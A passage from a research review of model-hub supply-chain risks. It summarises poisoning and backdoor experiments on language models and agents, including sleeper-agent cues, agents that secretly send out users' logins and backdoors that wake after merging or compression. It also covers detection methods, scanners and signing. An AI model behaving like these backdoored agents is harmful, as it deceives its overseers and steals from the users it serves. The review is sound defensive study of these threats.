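None of the investigators reported that an attacker had received a course mark, a grant or a payment for publishing. The attackers wanted passwords, access keys and computing power. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models earned cryptocurrency by mining it on their victims' servers, so they would have gained nothing from uploads that nobody ran. Pluto Security thinks the operator speaks Chinese, partly because of comments in the code, but nothing in the case suggests that the operator was a student, a researcher or anyone else who could claim a reward under China's policy of rewarding open-source work.

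A high place in a hub's public list of trending models is one of the rewards for publishing there, and the maker of the fake Privacy Filter used it to reach users. The system that awards this credit helped the attacker, although the credit was not the motive. Hugging Face would probably keep such a list even if nobody cared about the prestige, because users need some way to find new models. The risk comes from ranking models by actions that anyone can automate, whether or not marks or money are attached to the ranking.

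Credit might also help attackers by making their uploads harder to notice among those of students. Across the whole hub this effect should be negligible, since another 10,000 student models would increase the number of repositories by only 0.3%. It could matter more in a small category, such as medical models in Chinese, where a few hundred student uploads might make up most of the search results.

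## Laboratory experiments on poisoned data and backdoors

The documented attacks on model hubs did harm through files, templates and misleading pages, not through behaviour trained into the weights. Researchers therefore study backdoors by planting them in their own models. This lets them know exactly which training examples were harmful and train a second model without those examples for comparison. Their experiments measure what a bad dataset or model can do once somebody has accepted it.

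### The 250-document result

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the training data in a 2024 experiment. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces into which software divides text), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The researchers normally used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model.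 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is little more than a nuisance. Anthropic explains in its summary of the study that the team chose it partly because researchers can measure it right after a model's initial, general training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after fine-tuning.

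The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. Using 100 documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any of them.

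The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The smallest model nevertheless ended with the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents, the backdoors were of similar strength in all four model sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

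### Why more honest contributors may not help

If a dataset doubles in size and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poisoned share halves. An attacker who needed a fixed share would therefore have to write twice as many documents each time the dataset doubled, while one who needs a fixed number can use the same 250 documents in a dataset of any size.

This matters for datasets with many small contributors. Suppose an open dataset accepts up to 100 documents from each account, so an attacker needs three accounts to supply 250. Among 1,000 contributors, those accounts are 0.3%. If a reward brings in another 99,000 honest contributors, their share falls to 0.003%, which makes the attacker much harder to find without weakening the backdoor. The 100-document limit protects the dataset only if it is hard to open a second account.

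Inspectors also have to read more documents as the dataset grows. If they read 1,000 documents chosen at random from 100,000, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. If the dataset contains ten million documents, the chance is only 2.5%. To bring it back to 92%, they would have to read 1% of the larger dataset, or 100,000 documents, and they may not recognise a poisoned one when they see it.

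Poison that merely makes a model worse follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed this formula:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a is 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that a should generally be 2 if poisoning changes the training objective smoothly. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its error, so the damage from a small shift in its weights grows roughly with the square of the shift. In their real models, a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, but the damage still fell as the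 poisoned share fell. Extra honest data should therefore protect a model against careless or junk contributions, even where it doesn't protect against a deliberate backdoor.

### The number depends on the behaviour

The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour. Some other experiments have needed fewer poisoned examples and others many more. At the low end, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, although each figure comes from a single training run.

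Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed about a thousand poisoned examples to install a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer. The agent did what the user asked, but once a certain condition was met it also secretly sent out the user's login details. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of the requests that should have triggered it.

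No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at around 1,000. As in the earlier study, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data, which did not predict it. Results near the threshold also varied by chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training error, but the backdoor's success rate on triggered requests ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

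Both of these experiments poisoned the last stage of training. Poisoning the first stage is harder because developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their first-stage backdoors did not survive this later training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that these models learned only to produce gibberish, and that the largest was much smaller than the leading models. The result therefore does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

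*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) then tested a seriously harmful behaviour from beginning to end. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned web text and turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

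With 250 poisoned documents, none of the finished agents issued the command in any of five training runs. With 2,500, a model with 4 billion weights issued it on 1.4% of requests. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, a model of the same size issued it on 92.7% of requests when the trigger occurred naturally in the target's work, and on 10.5% when the trigger was rare text that the attacker has to insert. Agents trained only on clean data never issued the command.

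So 250 documents were far too few here. It is also unclear whether this behaviour depends on the number of documents. In single runs, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion weights but only 0.8% in the larger model, which was trained on more clean text. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, or the difference may be due to chance, since three runs of the same set-up ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

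At the 0.1% rate with the naturally occurring trigger, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The leading models are far bigger than any of these, and nobody knows how few poisoned documents it would take to backdoor them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can turn apparently harmless data into a working backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of requests that mentioned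 the name and to none of the others.

Longer training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by noting that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model cannot tell from these examples alone which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the model that the task by itself does not call for German, which leaves the name.

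The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary answers mixed with examples of a model cheating on tests. Each cheating example included an instruction that encouraged the cheating. When asked unrelated questions under the same instruction, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a model trained on the cheating examples alone.

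The models were small, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely. Unrelated examples weakened the effect. But datasets from many students doing the same assignment would closely resemble each other. A course that tested each student's dataset by training a small model on it could pass a dataset that becomes harmful when combined with the rest of the class's work. Testing the combined dataset as well would be safer.

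Clean data also helped hide the backdoor in the *SilentCall* experiments. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and the others would have been easier to catch.

### What derivative models inherit

Small contributors mostly release derivative models, so it matters whether a backdoor in the original model survives their changes. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a cue, such as the stated year, appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially from larger models and from those that reasoned in hidden text before they answered. In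 the same year, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in the first stage of training. One that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, while one that made it obey harmful requests mostly did not.

Later work suggests that a backdoor's survival through further training depends a great deal on whether the attacker planned for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on programming and mathematics problems. Two ordinary backdoors kept less than 30% of their effect, and often none, while one designed to last kept 99–100%.

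Some backdoors partly survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that made a model reveal its private instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor. A student who fine-tunes a backdoored model may therefore remove the backdoor by accident, but can't tell from the accuracy score whether they did.

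**Merging and compression.** Some changes to a model can activate a backdoor that was inactive in the original. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to stay inactive until the model is merged, meaning its weights are combined with those of one or more other models. The researchers also tested other changes on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The attack never succeeded on the unchanged model. After light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it succeeded in 0.83% of tests. After compression to eight bits per weight, it succeeded in 91.67% of tests with the trigger and 72.5% without it.

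The last figure means that compression had damaged the model's safety in general. An ordinary safety test would probably have revealed the damage in the compressed copy but would have found nothing in the original. This is one model and one compression method, but it shows that a clean result for an original model does not necessarily apply to its derivatives. A hub or course that gives credit for a merged or compressed model would have to test that version.

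The person who makes a derivative model can also add a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that someone who publishes a compressed copy has as much access to the weights as the original developer. Liu and Tsai found that outsiders can seldom check such a copy against the original.

An attacker who publishes a whole model can also poison more of the training data than one who contributes examples to somebody else's dataset and has to keep the poisoned share small to avoid notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a malicious model builder can poison most or all of the training data, while researchers have tested many defences only at poisoned shares of 5% or less.

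### Finding backdoors in weights

Ordinary tests do little to detect backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 standard benchmarks on their backdoored agents with 8 billion weights, and the average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. Four tests of safety, bias and truthfulness also failed to distinguish the backdoored agents from clean ones.

Microsoft's scanner first looks for memorised poisoned examples in text that the model produces without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a backdoor that responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to it. This suggests that the approach could miss triggers that can be phrased in many ways, although the paper did not test the complete scanner. The scanner also cannot repair a model. According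 to AI News, a company that gets a positive result mostly has to discard the model.

A tester who has both a derivative and its original can compare their weights. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so the difficulty is telling a suspicious change from a normal one. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of each change. The backdoored versions all followed a hidden rule that replaced one internet address with another. The reviewing model caught most of them and usually described the rule correctly, but it flagged only one of 47 when its instructions described the replacement as intended. A hub using this method would therefore have to be careful about giving the reviewer the publisher's own description of the model.

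*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used a numerical score to detect backdoors. Two of six clean models initially set off false alarms because the researchers had trained them at a lower learning rate than the others. After a correction, none did, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. The gap between the scores of clean and backdoored models was also smaller in other model families, and the threshold for one of those families was based on a single clean model.

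Pallakonda and colleagues found that the weights of their backdoored agents had moved further from the original than those of a clean agent, 2.2 times as far in the smaller model and about 1.5 times as far in the larger. They had a similar problem, though, because they had to train the clean agent themselves to know how much movement was normal, using the same data and settings without the poison. A hub could do this only if the publisher had described the training honestly.

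A scanner that needs no reference model would be more convenient, but such scanners have been less reliable so far. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on three backdoored models and five clean ones, and the scanner marked clean models as "suspicious". Earlier versions of the scanner had flagged a harmless programming tutorial.

Pallakonda and colleagues also made their agents choose words much more randomly than usual. The backdoored agents then attempted the theft on 2–4% of requests that contained no trigger, while the clean agents never did. This test requires only the weights, but the tester has to recognise the bad action. The same researchers built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *LoRAScan* (2026) similarly monitors adapters, looking for unusual activity inside them and rejecting prompts that seem to contain a trigger.

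| Method | What it checks | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads a summary (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*) | Changes in weights | 40 of 47 models (85%) | 7 of 320 models (2.2%) |
| Numerical score, corrected (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | Changes in weights | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 models |
| Action monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | An agent's actions | 100% of malicious actions | 1.73% of legitimate actions |
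| Prompt filter (*LoRAScan*) | Prompts sent to an adapter | 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts | 3.4% of 12,475 clean prompts |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first two rows count models, the third counts actions and the fourth counts prompts. An agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day would set off about 17 false alarms. The monitor's perfect detection rate comes from a single malicious action repeated in many conversations, so it may do worse against a variety of malicious actions.

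All of these tests used backdoors that the researchers had made themselves, in much higher proportions than anyone would expect on a real hub. If Hugging Face applied the first method to 4,000 new repositories a day and the error rate stayed at 2.2%, it would get about 88 false alarms a day and might flag no real backdoors. The method would be more practical for a university course with 200 submissions, where staff would have about four false alarms to investigate.

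### How poisoned data gets accepted

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. A real attacker first has to get them into the data. Anthropic argues that this has always been the main obstacle, and that the exact number of examples matters less. For instance, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make the page longer to fit in more poisoned text.

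Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted in public comments on web pages would be accepted into a training dataset. They altered saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for one large open dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments accepted.

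Automated posting could reach that many pages, but the poisoning had only a small effect on models that had gone through instruction training. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the poisoned model preferred it 54.0% of the time and the clean model 51.3%.

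These estimates apply to text that developers collect from the web and filter automatically. A dataset that a student uploads for course credit reaches users differently. Most people will ignore it, but a company that chooses it may well use all of it, including any poisoned examples. Whether the poisoned examples are accepted then depends on who picks the dataset and why, and a ranking or a reputation built on credit could influence that choice.

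None of these experiments varied what a contributor earned. They show that a small amount of poisoned data, once accepted, can sometimes do serious damage, but they don't estimate how many more attackers would try, or succeed, if a university or a token network paid for contributions. Researchers could test part of this safely by planting harmless marked errors in a dataset, paying volunteers under different rules to contribute and review, and counting how many errors reach the final version.

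## What maintainers and model users say they check

A backdoored model can do harm only after someone chooses to use it, and a bad change to a software project usually needs a maintainer's approval. Researchers have asked model users and maintainers how they make these decisions. Their answers help show whether users rely on signals that an attacker can fake, and whether maintainers have time to review more contributions.

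### How engineers pick a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, when the site had only about 60,000 models. They had written to the 50 most prolific uploaders with paid accounts and the 50 most prolific with ordinary accounts. The paper gives a response rate of 24%, but 12 replies from 100 people is 12%. Even the least active interviewee had uploaded four models, so the group probably knew more than most users do.

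The interviewees described similar routines. They searched the hub by task, chose one or more models, fine-tuned them on their own data and tested the results. Most used popularity to choose between similar ones. One said of a model with many downloads that "it could be a good start point to try". They also often chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed these companies had cleaned their data carefully.

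A high download count therefore helped a model onto the shortlist, and the engineer then tested it to decide whether to keep it. This is more careful than taking the top result and should weed out models that don't work, but a backdoored model usually does its job well, so it would usually pass these tests. Ten of the 12 mentioned missing information as a problem and nine mentioned performance claims that didn't hold up, while only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

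The preference for large companies gives some protection, since a stranger's upload would rarely make the shortlist, but that protection depends on users being able to recognise the company's real account. When Jiang and colleagues examined the hub's data, Hugging Face had verified only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%), and only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.2%) contained signed changes. These figures are about four years old, but the fake Privacy Filter shows that impersonation still works.

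People also use models without the documentation they say they want. The ninth most downloaded model in the 2023 study had no model card but received 6.9 million downloads a month, many of them presumably automatic. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) found that the quantity of documentation had not increased over time, despite new tools for writing it.

### Likes, downloads and long model cards

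*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face instead of asking people why they chose them. Users there can sort search results by downloads or likes, but the two counts agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings). An engineer who sorts by likes may therefore see quite different models from one who sorts by downloads.

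Likes are also scarce. Of the 967,002 models left after the researchers removed recent and small repositories, only 66,909 (7%) had at least two likes. A student could get a model past the other 93% by asking two friends to like it, so a course that graded students on their model's rank among all models would be easy to cheat. Reaching the first page of results would take far more likes.

Among the 66,909 models, popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. The researchers trained a program to recognise popular models from 31 such features, including model size and number of files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rate the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and about 85% when it was measured by likes.

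This doesn't prove that a long model card attracts users. Well-known laboratories have more resources to write one, and a publisher whose model is already popular has more reason to explain it. But if users take length as a sign of quality, a copied card like the fake Privacy Filter's would also attract them.

Neither popularity nor documentation guarantees good performance. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that a German model for detecting sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) ranked 12th for downloads but 266th on one of the study's tests. The paper also warns against assuming that a well-documented model works better. One specialised model is weak evidence about a whole hub, but the example shows why engineers still need their own tests.

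For datasets, the evidence concerns documentation more than users' choices. Yang and Liang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a description with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. In the most downloaded group, however, about 70% of the text described what the data was and how its files were organised, leaving the rest for other information, such as who collected the data and what might be wrong with it.

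### Labels that make users feel safe

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people about the risks of loading a model and analysed the answers of the 53 participants who had loaded or shared models. They recruited through social media and direct contact, so there is no response rate. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security, so people had less reason to exaggerate their caution.

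Participants saw short programs that loaded a model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one. In Keras, a framework for building models, the "safe_mode" setting is meant to stop a model file from running its own code. Turning it on raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. A similar PyTorch setting, "weights_only", raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest that the settings' names may explain part of the difference.

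Users trusted the first setting too much. The researchers had found ways around it, and although Keras fixed those flaws, Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on the setting as a security boundary. In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had labelled two of the researchers' harmful test files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported the format.

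A reward scheme could mislead users in the same way. If a university or ministry put a badge on every model that earned credit, some users would probably take the badge to mean the model was safe, even if the judges had only checked that it ran.

### Whether reviewers have time

In 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. It recruited them through newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the work (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Because the invitation was open, the response rate can't be calculated.

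Among maintainers, 59% said they were getting more contributions. On projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% said this, and 64% said reviews were taking longer. Their most common concerns were burnout (63%) and the quality of contributions (60%). Respondents estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were "slop", meaning poor AI-written work, but only 111 people answered that question and nobody checked their estimates against actual submissions.

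People who use AI also said that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). This could be consistent with the complaints about slower reviews, because if each review takes 40% less time, a two-thirds rise in submissions would use up the whole saving. Some maintainers may also have been thinking of how long a pull request waits before anyone looks at it.

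Adding reviewing capacity can attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer in 2025. Submissions and maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. Contributions from people later fell, but the increase in contributions from bots lasted. People's pull requests got through review faster, while bots' pull requests took longer. These findings come from project records rather than maintainers' impressions of their workload.

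The unitaryHACK event invites people to solve problems in open-source software for quantum computing. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that five of the ten maintainers who responded to a survey after the 2026 event said it had made more work than they expected. The organisers had already limited each participant to four open pull requests at a time to reduce slop. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, but a university planning to give credit for merged code should expect some projects to struggle even with a limit.

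Models uploaded to a hub don't need a maintainer's approval, so they would take up reviewers' time only if the hub or the course chose to review them.

### Written rules and actual checks

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most-starred active GitHub repositories in May 2026 and found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to oversee the work. Only 6% of all 1,000 repositories therefore had a written rule requiring disclosure, and 9% had one requiring human oversight.

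Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, later extended the study to 2,000 repositories and found policies in 245. Adding those of 36 well-known projects and organisations brought the total to 281. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code. The researchers see no sign of a move towards stricter rules, but the two samples differ too much to establish a trend. Only 31% of the policies covered issues, bug reports or security. The most common measure against slop was closing bad pull requests quickly, and the second most common was banning the people who sent them.

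Of the 119 Linux Foundation respondents who answered the question, 45% said their project had a formal policy either allowing or banning AI, whereas Hora and colleagues found one in 12% of popular repositories. The researchers may have missed rules kept outside the files they searched. The foundation's respondents may belong to unusually well-organised projects, and some may have counted an informal understanding as a policy.

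A written rule doesn't guarantee that a project checks contributions either. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that contribution guidelines often differ from what projects do. In the Linux Foundation survey, about a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted work. Others relied on reading the code or trusting contributors they knew. That trust may be getting harder to build. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers discussing AI at the EuroPython conference kept returning to the loss of human connection.

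Even the checks people report may be less thorough than they sound. In the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, six in ten developers said they read AI-written code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Maintainers nevertheless estimated that a quarter of submissions were slop. Both groups could be right, because the survey took 15 to 20 minutes, and people who send slop are unlikely to spend that long answering questions about it.

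Respondents also know which answer makes them look responsible. Someone who carefully checks large changes may forget the small ones they approved after a glance. Maintainers who say they read the code may sometimes mean an AI summary of it, since three in four use AI to help vet submissions, often by summarising them. Nguyen and colleagues avoided these problems by examining public code that used flagged models, and found no sign of provenance checks.

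About one in five contributors told the Linux Foundation that they never disclose AI use, which suggests that most do so at least sometimes. Yet *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found explicit disclosure in only 2.9% of 589,798 commits to 5,682 important repositories, although the monthly share had risen to 5.3% by July 2026. The low share doesn't show that contributors hid AI use in the other commits, because many involved no AI and projects more often ask for disclosure in the pull request than in the commit.

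Surveys about credit have a similar weakness. ModelScope's survey, for example, asked users what they would do, not whether formal credit had changed what they released. A university that gives credit could ask students which models and datasets they released only for the credit, and check their answers against their earlier uploads.

### Paid and unpaid maintainers

Tidelift (2024) surveyed more than 400 maintainers and reports that 60% were unpaid and 48% felt underappreciated. The survey's 55% gap between paid and unpaid maintainers is an average over 16 security and maintenance practices. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* gives much smaller gaps for three of the most common practices. The last column of the table shows each gap as a percentage of the unpaid figure.

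| Practice | Paid | Unpaid | Gap in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 76% | 68% | 8 | 12% |
| Automated code analysis | 75% | 59% | 16 | 27% |
| Fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% | 16 | 30% |

If the 55% is a simple average of relative gaps, the gaps for the other 13 practices must average about 62%. When a practice is rare, a small difference can produce a large relative gap. For example, if 10% of paid maintainers and 5% of unpaid ones followed a practice, the paid group would be 100% more likely to follow it, even though 90% of them did not.

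DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* argues that unpaid maintainers can't spare the time for this work. That is plausible, but differences in project size could produce the same gap even if pay had no effect. Suppose 80% of large projects and 40% of small ones use automated code analysis, whether or not anyone pays their maintainers. If three-quarters of paid maintainers but only a quarter of unpaid ones work on large projects, 70% of the paid group and 50% of the unpaid group will use it, a 20-point gap due entirely to project size.

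Companies also tend to pay for projects that are already well run, and maintainers whose contracts require certain practices have a reason to say they follow them. Payment may still work, especially when it depends on a practice the payer can verify. Two-factor login, which takes minutes to set up, has the smallest gap in the table, as one would expect if payment helps mainly by giving maintainers more time. But a large, well-organised project would also find the slower tasks easier, whether or not anyone paid its maintainers.

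## Tests of safeguards and of better reward rules

Few users check where a model came from, and many maintainers have no time to read more contributions, so a useful safeguard must require little effort from either group. Researchers have tested several safeguards but have less evidence on better rules for giving credit. Much of that evidence comes from Drupal, a website-building software project where companies compete for credit and the organisers have changed the rules to discourage cheating.

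### File formats and scanners

The easiest safeguard is a file that contains only the model's weights, with the code supplied by the user's own software. This removes most of the danger from malicious files, but it doesn't protect against backdoors or poisoned data, because the weights of a backdoored model are also just numbers.

As a compromise, some frameworks can describe the whole model as data in a single file that is advertised as safe to load. Digregorio and colleagues examined tools of this kind and found six previously unreported flaws, each of which could let a file run an attacker's code. They conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. A hub or university would do better to require weights-only files than to rely on a setting labeled "safe".

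Many models still come in older formats that can contain code, so hubs also need scanners. Ali and Case compared several scanners on a public collection of 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. Hugging Face uses one of these scanners, PickleScan, to scan pickle files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only the commands that a type of model needs | 84 | 51 |
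| ModelAudit | Searches the file for suspicious content | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Searches for listed dangerous commands | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Searches for listed dangerous commands | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and monitors what it does | 47 | 0 |

Published work has evaded file scanners, and none of the scanners in this comparison caught every published variant.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a real hub. When Ali and Case ran the file scanners on 10,000 recently uploaded models, the scanners together flagged 565, but only eight were malicious. A reviewer would have had to dismiss about 70 false alarms for each malicious model found.

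### Running the model in isolation

ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, avoids most false alarms by checking what a file does instead of what it contains. It works out the file's format and creates a suitable input, such as a random picture for an image model. It then loads and runs the model in an isolated process and records the resulting requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file, start a program or contact a server. Ordinary model software makes thousands of such requests, so the tool traces each one back to the step that caused it. It then compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. For example, it raises an alarm if a model opens a password file and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside server, but not if the model only opens the file.

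ModelShield caught only 56% of the malicious files in the comparison, but most of its 37 misses are less worrying than that figure suggests. Twenty-three of the missed files ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message, so they were probably demonstrations. Four more were broken or incomplete, and another contained no attack. The other nine needed software or an operating system that the test computer lacked. Once the researchers installed the missing software, the tool caught five of them.

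ModelShield also missed three of the eight malicious models among the 10,000 uploads, so a hub shouldn't rely on it alone. Adding file scanners would catch more attacks but bring back the false alarms. A hub could immediately block any upload that ModelShield flags, and have a person read files that only the scanners flag.

The tool seems fast enough to keep up with new uploads to Hugging Face. The median check took 12.3 seconds, and one copy of the tool could check about 4,850 models a day, while Hugging Face gains 3,500 to 4,000 repositories daily. However, this estimate leaves out download time, and the test excluded files over 5 GB. Ali and Case kept the tool running until August 2026 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. They caught one within an hour of its upload, but it had already been downloaded 126 times.

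This kind of monitoring addresses only malicious files. It can't distinguish a backdoored model that writes insecure code from a clean one, because both make the same requests to the operating system. ModelShield also doesn't list GGUF as a supported format, and all five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were in that format.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a checksum, or hash, for each file and signs the list of hashes. The user's software checks the signature and recomputes the hashes, which will not match the signed list if anyone has altered a file.

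Publishers once needed a long-lasting secret key to sign files, and a thief could steal it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the signing service Sigstore replaces that key with an ordinary login. The publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. A public log records the signature. The log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

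Suppose a student unknowingly fine-tunes a model on poisoned data that plants a backdoor, then signs the result. A company that checks the signature will correctly find that the files came from the student and haven't changed since they were signed, but the model will still misbehave when the backdoor's trigger appears.

Signing protects against a different attack, in which somebody replaces a trusted publisher's files, but only if the signature covers everything the user runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that signing only the weights leaves templates and settings open to tampering. Signing the whole release, and checking the signature each time the model runs, prevents the attack in that paper. Signing would not have stopped the publisher of the models with harmful templates, who could have signed the new versions.

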